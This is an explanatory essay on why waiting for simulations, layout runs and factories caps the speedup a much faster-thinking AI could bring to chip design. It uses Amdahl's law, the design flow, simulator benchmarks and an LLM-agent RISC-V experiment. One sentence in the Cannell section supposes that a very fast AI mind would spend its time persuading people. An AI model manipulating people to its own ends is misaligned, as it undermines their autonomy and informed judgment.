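# How computer speed limits what a fast-thinking AI could do for chip design

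## How a chip is designed, and which steps run on computers

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, and the metal wires that connect them. The largest processors now contain hundreds of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers write code that describes what the chip should do. Programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn that code into a map of the shapes that a factory will print onto silicon. The work passes between people and computers many times before the factory starts.

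If AI systems took over the engineers' work and thought thousands or millions of times faster than people do, the computers that check the design and lay it out would still run at the same speed, and so would the factories. How much sooner better chips would arrive depends on how much of a chip project is thinking and how much is waiting for computers and factories, which differs a good deal from one step to the next.

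### From specification to frozen code

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the route from idea to product into thirteen stages. The first is planning, in which managers and engineers study rival products and what they learned from their own last chip, then write a specification with targets for performance, power consumption, silicon area and cost. How long this takes depends only partly on how fast people think, because management also has to approve the budget and the engineers have to become available from their previous project.

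Architects then turn the specification into a block diagram. They decide how many arithmetic units the chip needs, how much memory to place near them and how wide the connections should be, and they give each block an area budget. They run simplified performance models, varying the size of each block in turn to find where extra silicon adds the most speed. How long this step takes depends mostly on how fast people work, though running the models takes some computer time.

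Next, engineers write the register-transfer level (RTL) code. A digital chip runs on a clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second in a fast processor. On each tick, small memory cells called registers store new values, and between ticks the logic computes the next ones. RTL code specifies which value goes into which register on every tick. In most large chips, only 20 to 30% of this code is new logic written by the company's own engineers, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest comes from ready-made blocks, many licensed from other firms. Of all the design steps, writing RTL is about the closest to pure thinking, because the first automatic check is a quick scan for coding mistakes that needs no simulation.

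Verification then checks, before manufacture, that the design does what its specification says. The usual method is RTL simulation, in which ordinary computers run the code one clock tick at a time and a test program compares the results with those of a reference model. Engineers write rules for legal inputs, such as valid addresses and well-formed data packets, and a program generates millions of random combinations that follow them, so engineers do not have to write every test by hand. A second method, formal verification, proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. It cannot handle blocks with a lot of wide arithmetic, so teams use it on selected parts and simulate the whole chip.

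Verification produces a list of bugs and a measure of how much of the design the tests have exercised. Its pace depends on both computers and people. One full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours, but people then have to work out why tests failed and write new ones for the odd cases that random inputs never reach. Wong and colleagues note that the last tenth of the cases can take weeks.

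Estimates of verification's share of a chip project vary. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, puts it at roughly half of project time. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total effort. These figures combine the hours engineers spend thinking about bugs with the hours machines spend running tests, so they don't measure how much of a project engineers spend waiting.

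Once the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL and allows only fixes that pass a formal review. The programmers who write the chip's software load the RTL into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured to act as another chip design, or into an emulator, a large special-purpose machine that runs a chip design much faster than software simulation does. This lets them start an operating system on the design months before the chip exists.

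### From code to silicon

Synthesis translates the RTL into logic gates, the elementary circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT. It takes the frozen code and a library of ready-made cells from the chip manufacturer, and produces a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The synthesis program tries thousands of alternatives as it trades speed against area and power. A different program then proves that the netlist and the RTL behave identically, and computer speed determines how long both programs take.

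Place and route is the computation that positions the components and draws the wires. It is the core of physical design, which Zang and colleagues call the most computationally intensive phase of the design flow. Engineers first decide the floorplan, the rough position of large blocks and power lines. Software then places millions of cells, builds the network that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same moment, and routes the wires through a stack of metal layers, as many as 19 in a high-performance AI processor. After each major step, it measures the timing and makes repairs, for instance by replacing a weak gate with a stronger one.

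A separate final check covers timing. Signals take time to pass through gates and along wires, and the slowest route between two registers, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. If a signal takes 0.2 nanoseconds to travel that path, the clock cannot tick more than five billion times a second. Transistors vary from one piece of silicon to the next, so the analysis has to cover fast and slow transistors, as well as high and low voltages and temperatures. Other programs check that the layout follows the factory's geometric rules, which can fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages, and that the wires match the netlist. They either pass the layout or list its violations. Computers run all these checks, and engineers decide how to fix the problems they find.

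When everything passes, the company sends the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. After that, the pace depends on the factory. The manufacturer makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, which cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip. It then spends some months producing the first wafers. Engineers mount the first chips on test boards and look for faults. If they find one that software cannot work around, the company needs a respin, a second round of manufacture with corrected masks. Respins are normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a post on the same survey, only 5% of the respondents who work on manufactured chips (as opposed to FPGAs) reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. A version that passes goes onto circuit boards for system tests and then into volume production.

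### The loop of change, run and inspect

In practice, most of the time in chip design goes into loops of repeated steps. *LiveSim* (Skinner, Possignolo and colleagues) describes the basic loop. An engineer edits the code, compiles it into a simulator, runs the simulation until the fault appears, studies the result and starts over. Compiling and studying take minutes, while the run can take hours. It is not unusual for an engineer to fix a bug, rerun the simulation and then hit another bug close to the first.

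A programmer follows the same steps, but compiling and testing an ordinary application often takes seconds. Some software environments let the programmer change a program while it runs and see the effect immediately. A compiler also catches hardware engineers' syntax errors promptly, but they can't quickly find out whether the design behaves correctly. An engineer who could understand a failure in one second instead of ten minutes would still wait just as long for the next run.

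Engineers may also have to repeat larger parts of the process. A flaw in the architecture may not show up until verification, forcing them to rewrite the RTL. If a path in the layout turns out to be too slow, they may have to change the code, then verify, synthesise and lay out the changed part again. According to *LiveHD*, a proposal for faster hardware tools, both synthesis and simulation can take hours after even a small change. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, points out that even a one-line change to a control signal that feeds many parts of the chip may disrupt placement and timing over a wide area.

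Chip design differs from software development only in degree, as Wang also argues. Software for aircraft or medical devices is hard to validate and costly to deploy, while engineers can often undo a change to an FPGA. What matters is how much it costs to discover a failure and whether the decision can be reversed. A software company can release a patch the same day, but a chip company can't correct a faulty circuit without a new set of masks, though new firmware can sometimes work around the fault. This is why chip teams put up with so many slow runs before tape-out.

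### How long a leading chip takes, and what it costs

In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say that reaching tape-out takes 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million, for teams of hundreds of people who typically start from an existing design. They give no source for this. Their company, Verkor, builds an AI agent that designs chips, so it benefits if conventional design looks slow and expensive.

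Other estimates of the design time are somewhat lower. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (2026), Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice-president for hardware, gave the norm as "18 months to two years, roughly". He was comparing it with the time from first RTL to tape-out on OpenAI's own chip, so planning and architecture probably add to it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, Marc Swinnen of the engineering-software firm Ansys gives 18 months and hundreds of designers for a new Apple chip. These figures are remarks by people in the industry, not measurements, but they roughly agree. A strong team needs about a year and a half to two years, three years is slow, and manufacture and testing add more months after tape-out.

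The cost of designing a chip is harder to establish. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US chip industry's trade association and the Boston Consulting Group, reproduces estimates by the research firm IBS. These rise from $29 million for a chip on the 65-nanometre process of 2006 to $542 million for one on the 5-nanometre process of 2020. The nanometre figures are now names for generations of manufacturing technology more than measurements of anything on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a still higher estimate for a 2-nanometre design.

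Such estimates are probably too high. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the IBS estimate for a 16/14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. A similar correction would lower the estimate for a 5-nanometre chip to around $280 million. The high estimates also assume that a chip is designed almost from scratch, but nearly every company reuses blocks, models and software from earlier work. The start-up Innovium built its first chip on $150 million of funding. Verkor's $400 million is therefore plausible for a leading chip, but it is not a minimum. It is also a poor measure of time spent waiting, because such totals include software, licences and prototypes as well as the engineers' time.

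### Transistor count, clock speed and computing power

"Better chips" can mean several things, and people often confuse them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A designer can use the extra transistors for more arithmetic units or more memory, but neither makes a single step of calculation faster.

Clock speed is the number of ticks per second. It rose a thousandfold between the 1970s and the early 2000s, to a few billion ticks per second, and has risen only slowly since then, mainly because faster ticking produces more heat than a chip can shed. Wires also limit speed. Wong and colleagues explain that on advanced processes, wires delay signals more than transistors do.

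Total computing power is the number of operations per second that a chip or a building full of chips can perform. For a simple chip, it equals the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each performs per tick, times the clock speed. A chip with 10,000 multipliers that each finish one multiplication per tick does 10 trillion multiplications per second if its clock runs at one billion ticks per second. Doubling the multipliers or buying a second chip doubles the total at the same clock speed. This is how computing power has kept growing fast while clock speed has hardly changed. Manufacturers also join several pieces of silicon in one package. AMD's MI455X, for example, reaches 320 billion transistors by combining 12 logic dies.

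Engineers can finish a thousand separate tests sooner by running them on a thousand computers. A single long simulation gains mostly from a faster processor, because each simulated clock cycle depends on the one before.

### Chip design and process development

The steps described so far take the transistors as given. Developing smaller or better transistors is a separate job called process development, usually done by a different company. For example, Nvidia and AMD design chips, while TSMC in Taiwan develops the processes and runs the factories. TSMC gives designers the information they need in a process design kit, which contains cell layouts, electrical models and geometric rules. Even its closest customers never see the manufacturing recipe, which includes the temperatures and etching chemicals.

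Process development also involves both computing and waiting. Engineers first simulate the physics of a new transistor, and the earliest versions of the kit are based only on these simulations. Later versions need measurements from real test wafers, so their timing depends on how fast the factory can produce them. For Intel's 18A process, customers had version 0.3 of the kit in September 2022, Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024, and the first processors went on sale in January 2026, 40 months after version 0.3.

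Chip design and process development do overlap. Large chip companies work with the manufacturer while it is still developing a process, and Wong and colleagues report that these companies can improve on the standard library by as much as 15% in performance, power and area by engineering their own cells. Still, a company that cut its design time from two years to two months would at first get better arrangements of the transistors already available, and would have to wait for the next process to be ready to get smaller ones.

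## Why a much faster mind would still wait for its computers

If an AI thinks faster but its computers don't speed up, every wait for them feels longer to the AI. Jacob Cannell explored this in a February 2011 essay on the web forum LessWrong. He imagined an artificial brain that copies the circuits of the human cortex, with one electronic memory element for each of roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells, so he supposed this brain would think a million times faster than a person.

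The thinking speedup, k, is how many times faster than a human engineer the AI thinks. Subjective time, or time as the AI experiences it, equals clock time multiplied by k. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a k of one million, a subjective year takes 31.6 seconds of clock time, which Cannell rounded to 30.

| Clock time | Subjective time at k = 10 | at k = 100 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
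| 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 11.6 days |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 11 months |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 4.2 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 2,700 years |

A gigahertz processor runs a billion cycles per second, but at a speedup k of one million, that is only a thousand cycles per subjective second. To the artificial brain, its workstation would seem about a thousand times slower than a home computer of the late 1970s. No graphics chip could draw the 60 million frames a second that would look smooth to it, so Cannell pictured the mind in a dark room with a text terminal. A fast internet connection would feel as slow as a dial-up modem.

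Cannell concluded that a much faster mind would do little engineering, because compiling code, designing a processor or working out how proteins fold would take too long to be worthwhile. Reading and writing need hardly any computing, so a mind that wrote one book per subjective year would publish a new one every thirty seconds. He therefore expected the mind to spend its time persuading people. By the same reasoning, writing a chip's specification or RTL code would be almost instantaneous, while simulation and layout would take about as long as they do now.

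### Where the factor of a million comes from

In the companion essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Cannell estimates how much faster an electronic brain could think. Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, so the brain takes roughly a thousand steps for each second of thought. An electronic copy that also needs a thousand steps, but runs at a billion steps a second, finishes a second's worth of thought in a millionth of a second. Cannell thought a later design that needed only a hundred steps and ran at 100 gigahertz might reach a billionfold speedup.

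An artificial brain made of the same silicon as a workstation would still find the workstation slow, because the brain has a separate circuit for every synapse and all of them work at once, while an ordinary processor carries out much of its work one instruction after another. A job that lasts 30 seconds on a one-gigahertz machine takes 30 billion clock ticks. In the same number of ticks, the artificial brain does 30 million seconds of thinking, which is most of a year.

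If the mind's hardware and the computers it uses both doubled in clock speed, a computing job would feel just as long to the mind. Cannell therefore expected computers to keep feeling equally slow to minds that run on the same hardware, however good the hardware becomes. But the thinking and the job would each take half as much real time, which determines how soon a better chip arrives.

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, only faster. Speeding up the agent alone has the same effect as slowing down its environment. The agent can think for longer before each decision, but it receives less new information per hour of thought, so its decisions become less informed. A chip designer's new information is mostly test results, and a very fast designer would have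 a long time to think about each one.

### Compiling and testing at a million to one

An ordinary desktop computer compiles a simple one-file C++ program in about a second. For a mind that experiences a subjective year in half a minute of clock time, that is less than two subjective weeks. Cannell wrote that even a simple C++ program would take a subjective year to compile, which is too high. Half a minute is closer to what a medium-sized project needs when the programmer builds all of it from scratch. After a small change, the compiler usually has to redo only the affected files. For very large programs Cannell's estimate is too low, since a build that takes an hour would last 114 subjective years.

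Most hardware jobs are at the long end of this range. Skinner and colleagues describe simulation runs that take hours, and a ten-hour run would last more than 1,100 subjective years. An engineer who fixes one bug and reruns the simulation would wait another thousand years or so to discover a second bug close by.

Distance would add a little to the wait. A message to a computer on the other side of the world takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, or two to three and a half subjective days at a k of one million. A fast mind would want its compiler in the same building, though this delay would hardly matter for a simulation that runs for hours.

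In a later comment on the same forum, Cannell argued that programming is closer to engineering than to mathematics, because everyone who compiles and runs a program is physically testing a theory about what it will do. He was answering someone who thought that software experiments, unlike physical ones, would speed up as the experimenter got better at analysing the results, a view he called a typical misconception.

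He was right about the time involved, because a test occupies a processor for the same number of seconds however clever the person waiting for it is. But he went too far in saying that compiling a program is exactly equivalent to building and testing a physical machine. A failed compilation wastes a few seconds of computing, and a programmer with more computers can run many tests at once, whereas a chip that fails after tape-out may have to be revised and manufactured again.

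### Thinking time plus waiting time

How much all this slows a project down depends on how much of the project is waiting. Suppose a project lasts for a time T when people do the thinking. Call the waiting share w: the fraction of T that goes on waiting for computers or physical tests. The project then consists of (1 − w)T of thinking and wT of waiting. An AI that thinks k times faster divides the thinking time by k and leaves the waiting time as it was:

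new duration = (1 − w)T/k + wT

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − w)/k + w)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to computers that can speed up only part of a program. As k grows, (1 − w)/k shrinks towards zero and the total speedup approaches, but never exceeds, 1/w.

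| Waiting share w | Total speedup at k = 10 | at k = 100 | at k = 1,000,000 | Ceiling, 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.90 | 16.81 | 20.00 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

A 24-month design project that spends 30% of its time waiting for computers has 16.8 months of thinking and 7.2 months of waiting. An AI that thinks 10 times as fast would cut the thinking to about seven weeks and finish the project in 8.9 months. At 100 times the speed, the project would take 7.4 months. At one million times, the thinking would take 44 seconds, but the project would still take 7.2 months, which the AI would experience as 600,000 years of waiting.

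Most of the possible speedup comes from the early increases in k. Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes a k of 9(1 − w)/w, which is 9 when the waiting share is 50%, 21 when it is 30% and 171 when it is 5%. If engineers' projects are 30% waiting, it therefore matters little whether a future AI thinks a hundred times faster than people or a million times faster. The difference matters much more if the share is 1%, because the total speedup is then about 50 at a k of 100 and close to 100 at a k of one million.

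### Two guesses from 2012

Two guesses at the share of chip design time spent waiting for computers come from a 2012 debate on LessWrong. The debate was about an older claim that each new generation of chips requires long simulations on the current one, however intelligent the designers are.

One commenter supposed that every year of progress under Moore's law requires a month of computing on the best processors available. If AI cut the human work to almost nothing, a year's progress would then take one month. The waiting share is therefore one twelfth, or 8.3%, which caps the speedup at 12. Transistor counts would double every two months instead of every two years. The commenter called this "pretty fast" but not a "hard takeoff", meaning a jump to vastly superhuman AI within days or hours. Only a very fast thinker would get close to the full factor of 12. The total speedup is 10.8 at a k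 of 100 and only 5.7 at a k of 10.

The 30% figure comes from an argument in the reply about how much a company should pay for faster simulation software. If a typical engineer spends "say 30%" of the time waiting for the software, that limits how much a speedup is worth to the company. Putting 30% into Amdahl's law gives the ceiling of 3.3.

Nobody had measured either number, and the 30% is a share of an engineer's working time, while the month is a share of a whole industry's year. The month also covers only computing. New transistors and chips have to be made in a factory too, and if that added just two months of unavoidable waiting to each year of progress, the waiting share would rise to 25% and the maximum speedup would fall from 12 times to 4 times.

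The commenter who suggested the month doubted that computing limited chipmakers' progress. If each generation had needed more and more simulation steps run one after another, progress should have stalled when clock speeds stopped climbing in the early 2000s, but it didn't. If the simulations could instead run in parallel, a rich company such as Intel could have bought more computers and pulled ahead of Moore's law. Intel hadn't, so something other than computing was probably the limit.

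The reply was that Intel had little reason to try. Chip companies bought enough computing to keep to their schedules, and buying much more was poor value when machines twice as fast would be on sale within a year or two. The need for computing also kept growing. A computer from 1980 would have taken months or years to simulate a processor from 2012. The reply is reasonable, though neither side had figures for what Intel spent. It also implies that the share of time spent waiting for computers depends partly on how much a company chooses to spend on them, which matters for what happens when the engineers think faster.

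### How fast AI models think now

Nobody has built the machine Cannell had in mind. He counted on memristors, electronic components that behave somewhat like synapses. Hewlett-Packard expected to have them on the market in 2013 but never delivered them. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which run on graphics processors or similar chips and write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

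Language models do not yet think millions of times faster than people, even though such a chip ticks about a billion times a second and synapses typically fire between one and a hundred times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the same forum, explains why, using the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI processor released in 2020.

One tick of the A100's clock is too short for any useful step of thought. Accessing the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and accessing the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, about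 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token.

The result is 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. Each token takes about 28 million ticks, whereas Cannell's artificial brain would need a thousand for a second of thought. The chip can work on many users' requests in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single line of thought, because the model needs all the earlier tokens before it can produce the next.

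One commenter on the post estimated that 50 tokens a second is about 20 words a second, while a fast typist writes perhaps one word a second. That comparison puts k at about 20.

Specialised chips are already much faster than this. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about the technology of 2025, cites a test in which hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras ran Llama 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, at 1,500 tokens a second, or 600 words a second by the same conversion. The essay also lists ways to make models faster still, such as shortening their written reasoning, compressing them and building their weights (the numbers learned in training) permanently into a chip. It suggests that all of these methods together could plausibly cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. That would be another 150-fold speedup, but it is a guess, and some of the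 methods may make the model's answers worse.

Writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about a problem that an experienced engineer solves at a glance, which makes the true k lower. But engineers don't type all day, and they go home in the evening, which makes k higher for a project that lasts months. For models and hardware of about 2025, k seems to be somewhere between 20 and several hundred, though it could be much lower or higher.

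In the same discussion, an AI hardware engineer argued that k could reach a million if a chipmaker gave every weight in a model its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, and might run one to two million times faster than the brain. Another participant objected that signals cannot travel faster than light. A single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and if a signal had to cross it on every clock tick, the clock could tick at most about 300,000 times a second.

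In response, the engineer proposed spreading the circuits over about 10,000 smaller chips joined by optical links, with each group of chips computing one layer. This avoids the limit on clock speed, but signals still take time to pass between layers, so the objection still partly holds. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine anyway, because the chips would make more money if many users shared them, and the physical world would limit research at much lower speedups.

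The dispute over a k of a million matters less for chip design than it might seem, because with a waiting share of 30%, a k of 20 already gives a total speedup of 3.0, against a ceiling of 3.3. A higher k does make shorter waits a nuisance. At a k of 20, a one-second compilation feels like 20 seconds and a ten-hour simulation feels like more than eight days. An AI at today's speeds can put up with its compiler, but it would still lose a lot of time to long simulations.

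### Measuring the wait on the critical path

Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing what share of a project's duration is spent waiting for computers. Asking engineers how much of their day they spend waiting usually gives too low a figure, because they do other work while their jobs run.

Suppose an engineer looks after two blocks of a chip. Each block needs four rounds of work, and each round consists of four hours of thinking followed by a four-hour simulation. The engineer thinks about one block while the other's simulation runs, so the whole job takes 36 hours and the engineer is idle only for the last four. Even if thinking took no time, the job would take 16 hours, because the engineer has to see the result of each simulation before making the next change to that block. Faster thinking could therefore speed up the job by a factor of at most 36/16, or 2.25. Calculating the limit from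 the engineer's idle time, which is 4/36 or 11% of the job, would wrongly give a factor of nine, because it leaves out the simulations that run while the engineer is thinking.

A better measure is based on the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Project planners call this chain the critical path, a term chip designers also use for the slowest route between two registers. In the example, the chain for each block lasts 32 hours and half of it is simulation, which gives a maximum speedup of 2. The true maximum is slightly higher because the second block also waits four hours for the human engineer at the start.

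A team that starts a 12-hour test run in the evening and reads the results in the morning may also not notice the wait. An AI that works around the clock and finishes the day's thinking in a few minutes would spend the next 12 hours waiting for the run. Each cycle would take a little over 12 hours instead of 24, so the project would go about twice as fast, however large k became.

Counting machine time overstates how long a project waits for its computers. A round of tests may use thousands of core-hours but delay the project by only an hour if thousands of processor cores share the work. Some runs only recheck finished blocks and don't delay the project unless they find a fault.

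The critical path can also change when thinking speeds up. Suppose a new block needs ten days of thinking and two of simulation, while another team lays out an older block with three days of thinking and six of computing. At human speed, the new block takes 12 days and sets the schedule. Its waiting share is 17%, which suggests that the project could go at most six times as fast. At a k of 100, the new block takes 2.1 days, but the older block still takes just over six, so the project goes only about twice as fast. Even a carefully measured waiting share from a human team's critical path can therefore understate how much waiting would limit a fast thinker.

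### How the waiting share would change

Amdahl's law also assumes that the fast thinker orders the same runs, on the same machines, as the human engineers did. This is unlikely, because companies and engineers chose those runs and machines to suit the speed of human thinking.

A company would have much more financial reason to run simulations in parallel or buy special hardware if a fast AI did the thinking. In the 24-month project with a waiting share of 30%, halving the waiting time would save a human team 3.6 months, or 15% of the schedule. A company might reasonably decide that this is not worth a building full of extra computers. With an AI that has a k of 100, the project would take 7.4 months, so the same computers, at the same cost, would cut the schedule almost in half.

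Engineers' habits would also change. They often run a simulation because it is easier than working out the answer themselves, which is sensible when a run takes an hour and the thinking would take a day. At a k of 100, the hour feels like four days, and the day of thinking takes less than 15 minutes by the clock. Programmers in the 1960s faced a milder version of this. Many handed in their programs on punched cards and got the results the next day, so they checked their code by hand first. A fast thinker would have similarly good reason to replace some of its runs with thought, where that is possible.

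A designer that thinks faster would also have more ideas to test, which would add to the waiting. An AI that comes up with a thousand possible layouts for a memory system in a minute may simulate them all, where a human architect would have tried five. The chip might be better as a result, but the project would not finish sooner. The AI would also have to wait for people if managers still had to approve the budget and human engineers still had to sign off on each change.

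A small addition to the formula takes in all of these changes. If the project's total waiting time shrinks by a factor r, then:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − w)/k + w/r)

If waiting for computers takes up 30% of the original design time and thinking becomes 100 times faster (k = 100), the total speedup is 3.26 when the waiting stays the same (r = 1). The speedup rises to 6.4 if the waiting halves and to 27 if it falls to a tenth, but drops to 1.6 if extra tests double the waiting. With the waiting unchanged, making the AI another ten thousand times faster (k = 1,000,000) would raise the speedup only from 3.26 to 3.33.

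## Where the computer time goes in chip design

Some of the longest waits in chip design come from RTL simulation, because an ordinary computer has to work out piece by piece what every part of the chip does on every clock cycle. Simulating one second of a large processor's operation can take more than a month. Layout and timing checks take hours or days per run, and simulating individual transistors can take weeks.

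### How a simulator computes one clock cycle

A simulator first converts the RTL code into a graph. Each node stands for a register or an operation such as addition, and each link stands for a wire. The simulator then sorts the nodes so that each one comes after the nodes whose results it needs. Registers complicate this, because a register's next value often depends on its current one. The usual solution, described in *GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is to split each register into two nodes, one for reading the old value and one for writing the new one. The simulator writes the sorted graph as C++ code, which a compiler turns into a program.

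A counter that runs from 0 to 9 and then starts again can be built from one register, an adder that adds 1, a comparator that checks whether the count is 9, and a selector that passes on either 0 or the adder's result. When the register holds 9, the program reads it, computes 9 + 1 = 10, finds that the count equals 9, and so selects 0 and stores it in the register. That completes one clock cycle, and the program goes back to the top of the list. In a larger design, the program works out every register's new value from the old values, because all the registers in the real chip change at the same moment.

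Verilator, the most widely used open-source simulator, recomputes every node on every cycle. Other simulators recompute a node only when one of its inputs has changed. This can save a lot of work. When Chen and colleagues simulated XiangShan, an advanced open-source processor, only about 4.6% of the nodes were active in a typical cycle. But keeping track of changes also takes time. In a simulator that skipped the inactive nodes, 82% of the branch instructions (the ones that determine which instruction runs next) only checked whether a node needed recomputing.

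### Why simulation is so slow

All the circuits in a real chip work at once, but the processor that simulates them can carry out only a few operations at a time. A design with more nodes therefore takes longer to simulate, even if the real chip would run just as fast.

Ordinary processors are also poorly suited to simulation. Most programs repeat short loops of instructions, which the processor keeps in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. A compiled simulator has separate instructions for almost every node and runs through them once per simulated cycle. *ARMOR* (Tang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that these instructions can fill hundreds or thousands of kilobytes, while the cache holds 32, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for instructions to arrive from slower memory. With Verilator, over 70% of the slots in which the processor could have started an operation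 stayed empty. Most of the nodes also handle values less than 16 bits wide, which wastes much of a 64-bit processor's capacity.

Chen and colleagues measured how fast Verilator, running on one thread of a desktop computer, could simulate four processors starting Linux. The last column of the table gives the time needed to simulate one second of operation if the real processor ran at three billion ticks per second.

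| Simulated processor | Nodes | Simulated cycles per second | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| stuCore, an undergraduate's design | 9,933 | 900,000 | 56 minutes |
| Rocket, a simple processor | 234,807 | 30,000 | 28 hours |
| BOOM, a more complex one | 571,038 | 9,000 | 3.9 days |
| XiangShan | 6,218,427 | 900 | 39 days |

Multiplying each design's node count by its simulated cycles per second gives between five and nine billion nodes per second for all four designs, so simulation speed falls roughly in proportion to the size of the design. The student's processor runs about 3,300 times slower in simulation than it would as a real chip, and XiangShan runs 3.3 million times slower. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human would experience the 39 days as more than ten years.

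XiangShan, as simulated here, is also much smaller than a leading commercial chip. If run time kept growing in proportion to size, simulating one second of operation of a chip with 64 such processors would take almost seven years on a single thread. Engineers therefore use software simulation mainly for separate blocks and short stretches of operation. For long runs of a whole chip, they use emulators. Siemens, which sells emulators, puts their speed at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of a simulator (*Accelerating your simulation runs*, 2024).

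Commercial simulators are probably not much faster than Verilator. Beamer found in *A Case for Accelerating Software RTL Simulation* that some open-source simulators outperform a leading commercial one. *FERIVer* (2025) gives 10,000 to 100,000 instructions per second as the typical speed for simulating a processor's RTL, which roughly matches the middle of the table.

Better software helps. Chen and colleagues' simulator, GSIM, started Linux on XiangShan 7.3 times faster than Verilator, which would cut the 39 days to about five. GSIM groups nodes that tend to change together, so one check covers the whole group, and removes nodes that don't affect the result. Tang and colleagues pack several narrow values into one 64-bit word and process them with a single instruction. Compared with the best existing simulators, this made simulation 1.6 times faster for general-purpose processors and 2.7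 times faster for AI chips, which contain many copies of the same circuit.

New processors help less. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia reported that VCS, a widely used commercial simulator, ran 1.5 times faster on Nvidia's new Vera processors.

The C++ code has to compile before the simulation can start. *RTeAAL Sim* (Zhu, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) compares Verilator with ESSENT, a simulator that writes out the entire graph as one long sequence of instructions. ESSENT's programs use the processor better than Verilator's, but they are larger and take longer to compile. The extra compile time is worthwhile for a long run, but not for a quick check after a small change to the RTL. The paper also presents an alternative that stores the circuit as data and processes it with a short, general program. The prototype reduces the compilation problem and runs at speeds competitive with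 Verilator's.

### The University of Tokyo experiment

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) reports how these delays affected AI agents that were designing a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The agents began with a simple design that finished one instruction per tick of a slow clock. They ended with one that can handle three instructions per tick and carry them out in the order their data becomes available. The final version ran CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors, about 21 times as fast as the first.

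A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL, tested it and analysed the results. In some of the work, a model from OpenAI or Anthropic assigned tasks and reviewed results, while a model from Alibaba's Qwen series did the implementation. For three of the changes that went into the final processor, the records show 11 messages from the person to the coordinating agent and 29 candidate versions of the RTL. The agents under the coordinating agent ran 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and four tests on the physical board.

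Itoh and Kadomoto then timed two ways of evaluating the finished design. They simulated its RTL with Verilator on one thread of a desktop computer, and they built the design on an FPGA and ran the benchmark there. The FPGA times include the build, which is mostly synthesis and place and route for the FPGA.

| Test | RTL simulation | FPGA, including the build | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreMark, 8,000 iterations | 3.91 hours | 24.5 minutes | 9.6 |
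| Embench, 18 programs | 15.05 hours | 65.7 minutes | 13.7 |

The measured part of CoreMark took 10.95 seconds on the FPGA board at 130.137 million cycles per second, or 1.425 billion cycles in total. The simulation took 3.91 hours, including the time to compile the simulator, so it ran at slightly more than 101,000 cycles per second. The FPGA ran almost 1,300 times faster than the simulation, but the time needed to build the FPGA version cancelled most of that advantage. Once it was built, loading it, running CoreMark and collecting the result took 27.5 seconds. Embench gained more than CoreMark because all 18 of its programs shared one build.

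At a thinking speedup of 100, the 3.91 hours would feel like 16.3 days. The 24.5 minutes would feel like about 41 hours, and another run on an FPGA that was already set up would feel like 46 minutes.

The comparison somewhat favours the FPGA. Itoh and Kadomoto measured the simulations and builds only once, and the FPGA build reused settings from earlier work and met its timing targets on the first attempt. Another build might need several tries. The simulation also used only one thread, although the 18 Embench programs could have run on separate processors. Still, the design is small enough to fit on a single modest FPGA board, and a larger design would slow the simulation much further.

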